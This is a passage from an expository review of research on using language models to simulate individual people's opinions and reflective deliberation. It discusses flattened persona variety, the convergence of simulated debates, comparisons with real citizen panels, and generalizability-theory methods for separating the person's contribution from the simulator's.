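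Richer records didn't improve predictions of behavior in economic games, in which participants decided, for example, how much real money to share with someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with interview and survey answers combined. Predicting the sample average for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and participants' own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21. The correlation with individual choices fell from 0.56 with demographics to between 0.45 and 0.50 with the richer records. Park and Bernstein suggest that interviews reveal how people see themselves and what values they express, but not how these turn into behavior when money is at stake. If they are right, this is a serious limitation for predicting what Ruth would do about a promise, but perhaps a smaller one for predicting only what she would endorse.

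The games also show why error alone is a poor test. Park and Bernstein trained an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' records and answers to the same questions. It had the smallest error in the games, 0.24, but gave nearly everyone the same answer. On the General Social Survey, the trained model did distinguish between people, but it needed more than demographics to do so, reaching 75.2% with interview and survey data and only 62.2% with demographics alone.

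Too little spread also distorts the results of simulated experiments. Psychologists usually express a treatment's effect in standard deviations, so the same change in the average looks larger when simulated people differ less. In five published experiments that Park and Bernstein repeated, demographic simulations exaggerated the effects by a median factor of 8.2. With interview and survey data, the factor was 4.9, partly because these simulations reproduced people's variety better.

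Newer models don't always do better on these problems. With demographic records, GPT-4o, an older model from OpenAI, lost little of the spread, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 lost 30% of it. But richer records corrected less of GPT-4o's error in the averages. How well personas vary therefore depends on the simulator, and a model that is better by other standards may produce less varied personas.

### Whether assistant training is to blame

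Wang and colleagues and Li and colleagues both attribute flattening to how developers train language models in general. If they are right, every available simulator has the problem. The rival view is that pretrained models represent human variety fairly well, and that researchers lose it by asking a model trained as a helpful assistant to play someone else.

Li and colleagues argue that a model that maximizes its success rate should always give the majority answer. Suppose 60% of nurses would break the promise, and a model answers "may" with probability q. Its chance of matching a randomly chosen nurse is 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q), which is highest when q is 1. In their abortion data, always giving the most common answer matches 56% of people, while drawing answers in the real proportions matches only 44%. GPT-4, whose groups were nearly unanimous, matched 49%. A simulator that varies too little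 can therefore score higher on accuracy than one that reproduces the distribution perfectly.

The arithmetic is right, but pretraining doesn't reward success rates. It penalizes a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that came next. In the nurses' case, the average penalty is −0.6 log₂ q − 0.4 log₂(1 − q), where q is the probability the model gives to "may". This is lowest when q is 0.6. A model that matches the real proportions has an average penalty of 0.97 bits. A model that gives "may" 99% probability has an average penalty of 2.67 bits, because it gives only 1% probability to the answer that appears 40% of the time. Ideal pretraining would thus preserve disagreement in the training text, though that text may not represent the disagreement among nurses. Li and colleagues' argument applies much better to later training that rewards a model for giving the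 preferred answer.

Kang (2026), in *User Simulation via Language Models*, argues for using pretrained models as simulators. He regards a pretrained model as a mixture of the many people who wrote its training text, and an assistant-trained model as a much narrower range of speakers. To simulate one person from the mixture, he proposes placing a *backstory*, a first-person life narrative, before the questions. The pretrained model writes each backstory itself in response to a prompt such as "Tell me about yourself." Kang then has each simulated person fill in a demographic questionnaire and matches them to real survey participants with similar characteristics.

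He tested this on surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization. The table shows the earth mover's distance between the simulated and real answers in a survey on biomedical and food issues. This is roughly how far the simulated answers would have to move along the answer scale to match the real distribution, so lower is better. For comparison, two random halves of the human sample were 0.057 apart.

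| Model and record | Pretrained | Assistant-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, short biography | 0.254 | 0.462 |
| Llama-3-70B, backstory | 0.227 | 0.413 |
| Mixtral-8x22B, short biography | 0.260 | 0.532 |
| Mixtral-8x22B, backstory | 0.247 | 0.472 |

The choice of model mattered far more than the backstory. Assistant training increased the distance by 0.19 to 0.27, while replacing a short biography with a backstory reduced it by 0.01 to 0.06. In Kang's results for the pretrained Mixtral on two other Pew surveys, short biographies came closer to the real answers than these backstories did (0.359 against 0.392, and 0.237 against 0.320). These results don't support his claim that backstories consistently outperform other methods.

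This is good evidence that assistant training makes simulated populations less realistic, because each comparison involves the same model before and after that training. But part of the bias is present before assistant training, as in the experiments on metaphors. Even the best result in the table is four times the distance between two halves of the human sample. With the pretrained Llama model and backstories, the distance rose with age, from 0.200 for people aged 18 to 49 to 0.242 for Ruth's age group and 0.303 for those aged 65 or over.

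Assistant-trained simulators also express more preferences in conversation than real people do. Kang had models play a traveler with a private list of preferences, such as a wish for outdoor seating. When the other party opened by asking how they were, the real person and the pretrained model said they were fine, but the assistant-trained model immediately recited preferences from its list. Across model families, assistant-trained simulators expressed 2.8 to 6.6 preferences per message on average, compared with 0.9 for people and 0.9 to 1.2 for pretrained models. A simulator that tries to use everything in a person's record could easily exaggerate the link between the record and the person's opinions. Given Ruth's interview, it might base her answer to a question on her nursing career when she would hardly think of it.

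Kang also tried longer backstories in the form of interviews. The pretrained model answers one question after another about the invented life, and an assistant-trained model rejects answers that contradict the rest. The aim is to avoid the failure that Wang and colleagues found, in which a persona responds as outsiders imagine a member of its group would, rather than as a member actually would. Kang reports that with these backstories, simulated Democrats and Republicans matched real partisans' misjudgments of each other more closely than with earlier methods, and that the backstories' length and consistency both contributed.

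None of this tests whether a simulator can represent a particular person. The backstories describe people who don't exist, and Kang compares whole groups of answers. A simulated population can have the right proportions while the wrong people hold each view, as in the example of the nurses and bankers. The model also writes the backstories, so its assumptions about which life histories go with which opinions can enter them.

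Park and Bernstein have the individual answers that Kang's comparison lacks, and their results count against the stronger claim that assistants are unsuitable as simulators. Claude Opus 5.5 is an assistant, yet when given rich records, it recovered more than half of the spread it had lost when given demographics, and its answers were closer to the real person's than to the stereotype. But their main simulations used only this model, so they can't show how well it would have done before its assistant training. To settle the matter for someone like Ruth, researchers would have to give the same real interviews to a model before and after that training and compare both versions' answers with those of the people interviewed.

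## Where simulated deliberations end, compared with real ones

The comparisons between personas and people so far mostly concern answers given on the spot. Ruth's runs include a deliberation, and a persona that resembles its person at the start could still diverge from them during it. Several researchers have let personas debate or reflect and recorded their final positions. In two cases they replayed discussions that real people had held, so they could also compare how the real and simulated discussions ended.

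### Simulated partisans

Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues ran an early experiment in which simulated Republicans and Democrats debated gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration (*Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, 2024). A language model wrote life stories for 40 agents of each party. Many debates also included a "default" agent, whose prompt told it only that it was an American, so that its opinions would show the model's own leanings. Before the debate and after every round, each agent rated how serious the problem was on a scale from 0 to 10. The ratings were not included in the conversation, so no agent could react to them.

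The default agent hardly moved, and the partisans moved towards it. On three of the four topics it leaned towards the Democratic view, and the Republicans gave up much of their position. On illegal immigration it had no clear leaning, and both parties moved towards the middle. The partisans moved in the same direction even when the researchers left out the default agent, so its presence doesn't fully explain the shift.

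Taubenfeld and colleagues then changed the model. They asked a Republican agent 100 questions about politics, collected 20 answers to each, and trained Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, on the answers. When they repeated the debates with the same life stories, the agents' positions shifted in the Republican direction. Training on a Democrat's answers shifted them the other way. In the notation p(c | r, s), the researchers held every record r fixed and changed only the simulator s, so the shifts are strong evidence that the simulator helps determine where a deliberation ends.

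The agents also differed from people when they debated members of their own party. Two simulated Republicans who debated each other became more moderate, whereas supporters of the same party in an English experiment became more polarized when they discussed policy together. Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, repeated the test with other models and a stricter format of ten rounds plus opening and closing statements. Republican agents again moved towards the neutral agent, while Democrats stayed roughly where they were. On some topics, however, like-minded agents reinforced each other's views. Moderation among like-minded agents therefore seems to depend on the model or the format, while the drift towards the neutral agent persisted when both changed. Bandaru and colleagues had another language model score the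 agents' attitudes, so the scores could partly reflect that model's own leaning.

Neither team compared its agents with people who had debated the same topics. The drift could in principle have been realistic, if real Republicans would have changed their minds in the same way.

### The same ending from different starting points

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* reports a larger test, run in 2026 with six language models. The test used 640 invented Korean citizens, each with a demographic profile and a short life story, and eight policy questions from two national surveys. Each question offered two positions, such as putting the environment or economic growth first.

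The personas represented the public poorly even before they discussed anything. With GPT-6-sol, the OpenAI model that the researchers used most, the share choosing the first position differed from the real share by 31 percentage points on average. For the other five models, the difference was 23 to 31 points. The researchers also compared answers to three environmental questions in their original form, with eight or nine options. Two GPT-6-sol personas of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same first and second choices 46–47% of the time, compared with 4–8% for two real respondents matched in the same way.

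The researchers then put the personas into rooms of six for three rounds of debate. Each agent privately chose one of the two positions before the debate and after each round. Some rooms started with three agents on each side, and others with all six on the same side. On six of the seven questions that allowed a comparison, GPT-6-sol's rooms ended close together regardless of how they had started. In an extreme case, another OpenAI model, GPT-6-luna, debated whether the government should first expand childcare or improve the school curriculum. Rooms where all six agents began in favor of the curriculum ended with all six in favor of childcare. Among the real public, 58% favored childcare.

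The table shows the percentage favoring the first-named position. The last two columns cover GPT-6-sol rooms that began evenly split. In the monologue version, each agent saw only its own earlier turns.

| Question | People surveyed | Model without a persona | All personas, before debate | After debate | After monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment or growth | 68 | 100 | 90 | 95 | 95 |
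| Legal penalties or voluntary efforts | 54 | 18 | 43 | 42 | 33 |
| Climate adaptation or energy transition | 70 | 1 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Renewable or recycling technology | 51 | 100 | 12 | 25 | 24 |
| Childcare or curriculum | 58 | 100 | 79 | 93 | 97 |
| Tax benefits or cash support | 56 | 0 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Easier home loans or reserved housing | 53 | 49 | 98 | 95 | 93 |

On all seven questions, the rooms ended on the side that most personas had chosen beforehand. On three of them (penalties, renewable technology and tax benefits), this was the minority side among real Koreans. The rooms were also far more united than the public on most questions.

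These results complicate the idea that agents drift towards the model's own opinion. Without a persona, GPT-6-sol almost always preferred an energy transition to climate adaptation, yet its personas preferred adaptation and the rooms ended almost unanimously in favor of it. On climate technology, the model itself preferred renewables, but the rooms ended in favor of recycling. Using a default agent like the one in the American debates to predict the ending would have given the wrong result both times. The simulator's assumptions about people with certain lives can evidently outweigh the answer it would give without a persona. If a researcher asked the simulator about promises to the dead without mentioning Ruth, and it gave the opposite answer to the one from her 950 runs, this would show that her record made a difference, but not that the difference came from her values, since any persona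 might have had the same effect.

### How agents persuade themselves

Hiding the other agents' turns barely changed most of the averages in the table, but agents did affect one another somewhat in individual rooms. With GPT-6-sol, the difference between the debate and monologue versions of a room was about a third of an agent larger than the difference between two runs of the monologue. Most of that extra difference came from the question about penalties, the only one on which its personas were closely divided, so discussion apparently mattered most where the simulator had no strong preference.

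The agents changed sides much more often when they wrote something. When the researchers only repeated the same private question, 16% of GPT-6-sol's answers changed, and the rooms stayed close to an even split. When the agents spoke, about half changed sides. One explanation is that a model tends to write reasons for the side it favors, whichever side its persona started on, and that its next answer then follows from those reasons.

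A further experiment fits this explanation. The researchers showed agents an argument against their current position and varied only its labeled source. With GPT-6-sol, 93% of agents switched sides when the argument was labeled as coming from their own previous turn, 75% when it had no label, 34% when it was attributed to an expert, and 18% when it was attributed to another participant. In all six models, agents followed a statement labeled as their own at least 81% of the time.

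Agents also changed sides less often when the prompt for the first turn stated their starting position in a single line. The share that changed sides fell from about half to 1% or less for GPT-6-sol, and to between 1% and 27% for the other models. Hiding an agent's earlier turns when asking for its position restored much of the movement. The researchers can't say whether the agents were being consistent, had persuaded themselves by repetition, or had read the line as an instruction.

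Ruth's runs could be unanimous because the simulator repeats a view she stated in the interview without testing it, or because it writes every deliberation toward the same conclusion. A repeated view at least comes from Ruth, but she might have rejected it on reflection.

Reading a deliberation would be of limited help in telling whether its outcome was fixed. Two language models from other developers rated the debates on how well the agents justified their views, how respectful they were and how directly they answered one another. Debates in which a restated position had kept every agent from changing sides scored at least as high on all three measures as debates in which almost half of the agents changed sides. A run in which Ruth carefully weighs both options may therefore have had a fixed outcome from its first sentence.

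### Six simulators and a real citizen panel

In 2017, a South Korean citizen panel considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The organizers surveyed the panel before it received information, after presentations and study materials, and after a three-day deliberation. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* includes a replay of this process with 498 agents, each built from the age, sex, province, occupation and party of a real respondent to the first survey. The agents read a short summary of each side's case and then debated in groups of six.

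The table gives the percentage in favor of resuming construction among those who chose a side.

| | Before information | After information | After deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 |
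| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 |

Three days of discussion barely changed the panel's overall opinion, and 59.2% favored resuming at the end. All six simulations ended with a majority for halting. GPT-4.1-mini came closest to the panel, with a tiny majority for halting, but its support for resuming was still 10 points lower than the panel's, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 15 points.

Before the agents received any information, the highest and lowest of the six models were 60 points apart. After deliberation, they were less than 19 points apart and all on the same side. Without the panel's results, a researcher would probably have found this encouraging, because deliberation had brought models from four developers closer to agreement, much as one might hope idealized reflection would.

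The models' average became less accurate after deliberation. Before information, the six models averaged 54.8%, only about two points from the panel's 57.0%. After deliberation, they averaged 41.5%, almost 18 points too low. The typical error of a single model hardly changed, going from 17.0 points to 17.7. But at first some models were too high and others too low, so their errors largely canceled, and by the end every model was too low. In the worked example, spreading Ruth's runs over ten simulators helped because their errors were independent, but here deliberation removed much of the benefit of using several simulators.

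The models' shared training may not be the only cause. All six read the same two summaries, which the researchers had written for the experiment, and support for resuming fell immediately afterwards in five of them. The real panel's support rose slightly after it received much fuller materials. If the summary of the case for halting was more persuasive, the models shared flawed information, like an interview with Ruth from an unusual week. The agents also lacked the real event's expert presentations, question sessions and moderated discussions. A better replay might have come closer to the panel's result, but nobody could have told from the models' agreement that this one had gone wrong.

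When asked directly, all six models correctly said that the panel had recommended resuming, so ignorance of the outcome wasn't the problem either. This knowledge evidently didn't steer the agents. When the researchers gave the plant a fictional name, no model came more than 2 points closer to the panel's final result, and three moved further away.

Telling the agents how their respondents had answered the first survey brought the final results closer to the real ones, to between 43% and 54%, mostly because agents adopted the side they were told. Among agents that had chosen the other side after reading the summaries, at least 88% still ended on the side they were told. The improvement is therefore poor evidence that the simulations captured how people deliberate. The organizers released individual answers only for the first survey, so nobody can check which real panelists changed their minds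 and whether their agents did too.

### Groups that agree on a logic puzzle

*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) used the Wason selection task. Unlike nuclear policy questions, this task has an agreed correct answer, so researchers can distinguish agreement on the truth from agreement on a mistake. Participants see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and decide which to turn over to test a rule, such as "every card with a vowel has an even number on its back." The correct choice is the vowel and the odd number, because only those cards could break the rule. Only 11% of the participants in Shao's sample chose correctly at first.

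The data came from DeliData, a collection of real groups that discussed the puzzle in a text chat and could revise their answers. Shao replayed 100 of these groups with one agent per participant, using DeepSeek's V4 Flash in chat and reasoning modes. Each agent received its participant's original answer and, in the main version, an instruction to defend it, with a reminder at every turn. Agents could speak or pass.

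The share of real groups that agreed ranges from 24% to 57%, depending largely on how one counts the fifth of participants who never posted a message. The simulated participants almost always spoke. Among the 45 groups in which every real participant spoke, 51.1% reached full consensus. Simulations of the same groups did so 85.2% of the time in chat mode and 95.6% in reasoning mode. Shao chose this comparison after seeing the results, so it calls for some caution. But the comparison planned in advance, which covered all 100 groups, gave larger gaps, and one based on the answers people formally submitted gave almost the same gaps of 34 and 44 points.

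To find the source of the agreement, Shao reran the discussions but hid each agent's messages from the others. Both conditions had the same number of rounds. The percentages are of all 100 groups.

| | Chat mode | Reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus, peers hidden | 31.0 | 91.0 |
| of which on a wrong answer | 4.7 | 0 |
| Consensus, peers visible | 87.0 | 100.0 |
| of which on a wrong answer | 32.0 | 11.7 |

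With peers visible, both modes produce nearly unanimous groups, but for different reasons. In reasoning mode, agents that began with different answers and never communicated still reached the same answer in 91% of groups, so conformity can't explain their agreement. Something the simulator brought to every agent, presumably skill at the puzzle or familiarity with it, overrode the answer in the agent's instructions. Only 17% of reasoning-mode agents kept their assigned answer throughout the main experiment. Groups averaged just under four agents, so a 98% chance of each agent finding the solution independently would be enough to produce 91% consensus.

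In chat mode, the simulator by itself produced less agreement than the human groups had shown. Seeing other agents' messages added 56 points to agreement, compared with 9 in reasoning mode, and raised the share of groups agreeing on a wrong answer from 4.7% to 32.0%. The share agreeing on the correct answer also rose, so some agents may have accepted good arguments, but errors spread too. Discussion had a much larger effect here than in most of the Korean debates, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to say why.

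Each of Ruth's runs involves a single agent, so her 950 resembles the result with hidden peers. In groups, hiding the peers separates the effect of conformity from the effect of what the agents share, but it doesn't show whether what they share came from the simulator or from a common record. Shao could attribute it to the simulator because the agents in almost every group started with different answers.

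In the main experiment, most groups in reasoning mode agreed on the correct solution. To check how much this depended on the puzzle being famous, Shao replaced its letters and numbers with the words maple, birch, lantern and candle, while keeping the logical structure. Groups in reasoning mode still reached consensus 98.7% of the time, compared with 96.0% in the main experiment. But the share that agreed on the correct answer fell from 84.0% to 24.7%, and the share that agreed on a wrong one rose from 12.0% to 74.0%.

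The new wording made the rule less natural, and most groups ran this version only once, so the percentages are less certain. It seems more likely that all the agents misread the puzzle in the same way than that the wrong answers spread through discussion, since peers had made little difference in reasoning mode before. But Shao didn't repeat the test with hidden peers on the reworded puzzle, so discussion remains a possible cause. If the agents did share a misreading, their error resembles that of a simulator whose weights lead it to misread Ruth's record the same way every time.

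Simulated groups can converge less than real ones. Shao also simulated a classroom discussion in which 20 Japanese participants, in five groups, had considered the ethics of using AI in hiring. Participants who had looked for a job began with rather different opinions from those who hadn't. The real discussion reduced the distance between the two sets of opinions, on a combined scale, from 2.59 to 0.60. In the main simulations, the distance shrank only about a third as much. Reminding the agents of their opinions at every turn brought the two sets closer together, which counts against the explanation that agents keep the opinions stated in their prompts, as in the Korean debates. The study had few participants and one simulation per condition, so it is mainly a reason not to correct every simulation for excess agreement by a fixed amount.

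### Voting for someone's long-term interests

The debaters in these experiments simulated people as they are now, whereas idealizing subjectivism concerns what a person would value after improving on their present attitudes. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and Bakker, 2025) reports the closest existing experiment, which uses a distinction from political theory. A *delegate* votes as the people represented would vote, while a *trustee* votes for what the trustee judges to be in their interest, even against their stated opinions. The paper draws a parallel with Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition.

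They had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 imaginary Americans and gave these to four models from OpenAI and Anthropic. As a delegate, the model predicted how the person would vote on a policy. As a trustee, it estimated how well a yes vote and a no vote would each serve the person, from 0 to 100, in each of six five-year periods. The total for a vote is

U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + ... + α⁵u₅

where u₀ is the score for the first five years and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. The trustee chooses the vote with the higher total. At α = 1, the last five years count as much as the first. The researchers also used a simpler version with one short-term and one long-term score. Finally, they asked each model for its default position without any biography.

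On ten contested policies, including the minimum wage, abortion and immigration, giving more weight to the long term moved the votes towards the model's default. Agreement rose from 57% to 72% for Claude Sonnet, 65% to 78% for Claude Haiku, 63% to 83% for GPT-4o, and 62% to 73% for GPT-4o mini. On universal healthcare, it rose from about 65% to between 96% and 100% in all four models. The minimum wage was one of the exceptions, as Claude Sonnet's trustee agreed with its default 28% of the time and its delegate 36%.

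The change was concentrated in people whose views had differed from the default, as these averages over the four models show.

| Imaginary voters | Agreement with the default as delegate | As long-term trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank from 73 points for delegates to 24 for trustees. If the averages are treated as results for a single question, the mutual information between a vote and the voter's party fell from about 0.36 bits to about 0.05. The votes depended much less on who the person was, at least as measured by party. In an experiment with Ruth, her simulated conclusions might likewise depend much less on her record when the question is what she would think at her best than when it is what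 she thinks now.

Someone who expects people to converge on reflection, as Yudkowsky hoped, might welcome this fall in partisan disagreement. Fulay and colleagues offer some evidence that trustees can be better informed. On five policies where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and carbon emissions, Republicans' agreement with the experts rose from 68% to 87%. But every model's default matched the experts on all five, so a trustee that drifted towards its default for no good reason would have improved just as much. The votes also moved towards the default on the contested policies, where there was no expert view to match.

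Better information and the simulator's prior therefore predict much the same pattern. The experiment can't separate them, because the voters don't exist and nobody can ask what they came to think. A trustee's judgment also differs from idealized reflection, because the model estimated what would be good for a person, whereas idealizing subjectivism depends on what the person would come to endorse. Ruth might endorse keeping a promise even though she knows it would leave her worse off. An estimate of her welfare depends directly on the model's own ideas about a good life, and a simulation of her reflection might depend on them less.

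Nobody has yet tested a simulation of one well-documented person reflecting privately at length. The most detailed records in these experiments were invented life stories. For real people, the simulators had only a line of demographic facts, a single answer to a puzzle or a short opinion profile. The Korean monologues come closest to Ruth thinking alone, but each consisted of three turns of two to four sentences, with the models' reasoning modes turned off. The researchers compared them with debates among agents and with a real panel that had deliberated together, but not with people who had thought about the question alone. A two-hour interview might keep a simulator closer to Ruth's outlook than a life story does. In a reflection of many pages, the simulator would also be influenced by much more of its own text.

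## Separating the person's contribution from the simulator's

When Taubenfeld and colleagues kept every life story the same and changed only the model, the debates reached different outcomes. This showed that the simulator matters, but not how much the life stories matter. To measure both, a researcher can use a *crossed design*, giving every person's record to every simulator and running each pair several times. Ruth's thousand runs all pair one person with one simulator, so there are no runs with another person or simulator to compare them with.

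### Every record through every simulator

The method comes from *generalizability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed in the 1960s and early 1970s for psychological and educational tests. It can show, for example, how much an essay's mark depends on the pupil and how much on the examiner who happened to read it. With people in place of pupils and simulators in place of examiners, each run's score is a sum:

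score = overall mean + person + simulator + interaction + run noise

The person term is a person's average across all simulators minus the overall mean. The simulator term is a simulator's average across all people minus the overall mean. The interaction is what remains of a cell's average after subtracting the overall mean and both terms, so it reflects how one simulator represents one particular person. Run noise is the variation between runs within a cell. With only one run per cell, the researcher can't tell the interaction from the noise.

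In an invented example, two new simulators, also called A and B, each simulate persons P and Q reflecting on Ruth's question. A score of 10 means breaking the promise is clearly permissible, and 0 means it clearly isn't. Each entry averages enough runs to make the noise negligible.

| | Simulator A | Simulator B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person P | 7 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Person Q | 8 | 5 | 6.5 |
| Average | 7.5 | 4.5 | 6 |

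Each simulator's average lies 1.5 points from the overall mean, and each person's lies 0.5 points from it. The squares of these distances, summed over the four cells, are 9 for the simulators and 1 for the people. The squared distances of the four scores from the mean add up to 10, so the simulator accounts for 90% of the variation between cells and the person for 10%. There is no interaction, because the overall mean plus the person's and the simulator's differences from it equals each score exactly. For P under A, for instance, 6 − 0.5 + 1.5 = 7.

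A researcher who had only P's runs under A would see them cluster tightly around 7 and conclude that P takes a permissive view. Under B, runs from the same record cluster just as tightly around 4. But Q scores one point higher than P under both simulators, so that comparison doesn't depend on which one the researcher used.

Generalizability theory distinguishes *relative* decisions, such as ranking pupils, from *absolute* ones, such as deciding who passes. A lenient examiner who marks everybody does no harm to the ranking but can change who passes. For n simulators with k runs per cell, the theory measures dependability for relative decisions by

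Var(person) / (Var(person) + Var(interaction)/n + Var(noise)/(nk))

and for absolute decisions it adds Var(simulator)/n to the denominator. The table implies variances of 0.5 for people, 4.5 for simulators and 0 for the rest. Its relative dependability is therefore 1, while its absolute dependability is only 0.1 with one simulator and about 0.53 with ten. (Nobody should trust variances estimated from two people and two simulators. A real study would need many more of both.) The argument from agreement makes an absolute claim, that Ruth would conclude she may break the promise. The crossed design is much better at supporting the relative claim that she leans further that way than someone else.

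Even the relative claim depends on the simulators not making the same mistakes about particular people. If both add two points to everyone's score, the differences in the table stay the same, so no comparison within it can reveal the bias. Errors in the records have a similar effect. If Q gave the interview in an unusual week, both simulators may score Q too high, and the excess becomes part of Q's person term. The person term therefore contains the person's values plus any error about that person that all the simulators share.

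The percentages also depend on which simulators took part. If B scored everyone only 0.2 points lower than A, the person's share would rise from 10% to 96%, even though P and Q would still differ by one point. A large share for the person can just mean that the researcher chose similar simulators.

Interaction is a bigger problem for the relative claim. If Q's score under B were 3 instead of 5, Q would be a point above P under A and a point below P under B. Their averages would be equal, so the person term would be zero. A researcher who used only A would still see a difference between P and Q and might well mistake it for information about them.

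Counting yes and no answers can create an apparent interaction where none exists. Suppose a person's scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, and a run counts as "may break the promise" when it scores above 5. A one-point difference between two people then raises the share of such runs from 50% to 69% in the middle of the scale, but only from 95% to 98% near the top. Two simulators could therefore produce the same score difference between two people but different gaps in the tallies. Ruth's 950 is close to the ceiling, so it would be better to collect scores than yes or no answers.

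### How much of a reading is the simulator's own

Nobody seems to have run this design on simulated reflection, but researchers have run it with words in place of people. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had ten open-weight models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how exciting a word is, how concrete it is, and how closely it relates to morality. Each model rated each word five times on each scale, for about 75 million ratings in all. They then split each rating into the same parts:

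rating = overall mean + trait + bias + idiosyncrasy + residual

The trait is the part of a word's rating that the models share, and the bias is one model's tendency to rate everything high or low. Idiosyncrasy is the interaction between model and word, the part of a model's rating that is specific to that word. The residual is the variation between repetitions.

On average, traits accounted for 32.1% of the variation, idiosyncrasy for 16.9%, and bias and residual noise for the remaining 51%. Idiosyncrasy ranged from 4.8% for how positive a word is to 34.0% for whether it seems masculine or feminine. When Kriegmair and Wulff simulated data with no idiosyncrasy, idiosyncrasy came out below 0.033% in the same analysis, so the result isn't a product of the method. The deviations also formed a pattern. A model's deviations on one scale were 1.7 to 3.4 times as predictable from its own deviations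 on the other scales as from other models' deviations.

If simulators differ in how they interpret people as much as these models differ in how they rate words, about a third of the differences between people under any one simulator would be specific to that simulator (16.9 out of 16.9 + 32.1). Averaging ten simulators would reduce this share to about 5%. The rest would reflect agreement among the models, which could still be wrong. Individual models' ratings correlated with people's at only 0.48 to 0.67. A two-hour interview also provides much more information than a word, and that could either leave a simulator less room for its own interpretation or give it more to interpret.

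The design can include questions as well as people. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, applied generalizability theory to a survey whose participants had answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. They subtracted the average answer to each question. Of the remaining variation, 38.8% was noise that changed between the two occasions, 6.4% came from some people generally answering higher than others, and 54.8% came from stable views that particular people held on particular questions.

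Ruth's view of promises to the dead is of this last kind, and simulations based on participants' earlier survey records recovered only about a tenth of it. They recovered roughly a quarter on ten questions about policies but less than 1% on 29 questions from other tasks, though people's stable views were about equally varied in both sets. Ahn and colleagues can't say whether the records contained more relevant information about the policies or the model made better use of what they contained.

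### Cheaper checks on one simulator

A researcher with one simulator and a fixed number of runs can still learn a good deal by changing the simulator's input. The researcher could run Ruth's record a hundred times instead of a thousand and use the other 900 runs for nine variations of it. A hundred runs are enough to estimate a 95% rate to within about four percentage points.

| Change | What it isolates | Result that counts against Ruth as the source |
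|---|---|---|
| Remove the record | The simulator's answer for nobody in particular | Still about 95% "may break" |
| Use another person's record | Whether it matters whose record it is | About 95% even for people with opposite values |
| Reverse one decisive fact | Whether the simulator uses the most relevant evidence | The count hardly moves |
| Start from the opposite view | Whether every deliberation leads to the same place | The same ending from either side, for other people too |
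| Reword or negate the question | Whether answers follow the meaning or the wording | "Yes" to both the question and its negation |

Removing the record is the easiest check to misread. If the count stays at 95%, the simulator can reach the conclusion without Ruth's record, though she may still agree with it. If the count falls to 30%, almost any persona might have had the same effect as her record, as the Korean debates showed.

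Ahn and colleagues used people's real answers to measure how much a record helps GPT-4.1 predict each person's deviation from the average answer. The squared correlation was 0.10% with an empty record, 2.19% with demographics and 4.44% with the full record. Demographics alone provided about half of the small improvement. To confirm that the predictions were about particular people, they reassigned each participant's predictions to somebody else in the same study 10,000 times, and the squared correlation never exceeded 0.036%.

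Ruth's real answer isn't available, but her researcher can still give the simulator other people's records and compare the counts. The record of a banker with a different outlook would test whether the simulator reaches the same conclusion for everyone. The record of a second retired nurse of 61, whose interview consistently puts loyalty first, would test whether it relies on a stereotype. If her runs also end in "may break the promise" 95% of the time, the simulator is probably responding to profession and age much more than to the interviews.

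Changing a single fact gives the researcher more control than changing the whole person. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) does this with short persona descriptions. It changes one field, has the model complete a 68-item questionnaire, and measures how the scores change. Suppose Ruth's interview mentions that she broke a promise to her late mother for her brother's sake. The researcher could change this so that she kept the promise, her brother suffered for it, and she has never regretted it. If 95% of the runs still end in "may break", the best evidence the simulator has is not affecting the result. The researcher should also change something that shouldn't matter, such as Ruth's home town, to see whether the count changes just as much. Neither test shows how much the count *should* change. A real Ruth who had kept that promise might also have said other things differently in the interview.

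A simulator's own position can affect how it reads a person even when the evidence about that person stays the same. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mind or Message?*, had language models negotiate over several issues and then froze the transcripts. Another model, which had a stake of its own but hadn't taken part, read each transcript and tried to identify what mattered most to one of the negotiators. It was right 66.6% of the time when its private interests matched that negotiator's and 51.6% when the researchers inverted them. Rewriting the negotiator's messages in a different tone changed accuracy by 5.3 points, and adding a label about seniority had no effect. The model apparently attributed some of its own interests to the negotiator, which gave it the right answer when the two coincided. A simulator that happens to share Ruth's values could seem perceptive for the same reason,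 and then misread people whose values differ from its own.

If a person's values settle the question, her persona might well reach the same conclusion even when started from the opposite view. This is the kind of convergence Yudkowsky hoped for, and it counts against Ruth only in combination with the record swap. If Ruth's runs end in "may break" from both starting points and the loyalty-minded nurse's end in "may not" from both, the record determines the outcome. If both women's runs end in "may break" from both starting points, the simulator probably does.

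### Rewording and negation

A researcher could ask half of Ruth's runs whether breaking the promise is permissible and the other half whether it is wrong. If 95% of the first half answer yes, about 5% of the second half should answer yes. If 95% of each half answer yes, the agreement reflects a tendency to say yes.

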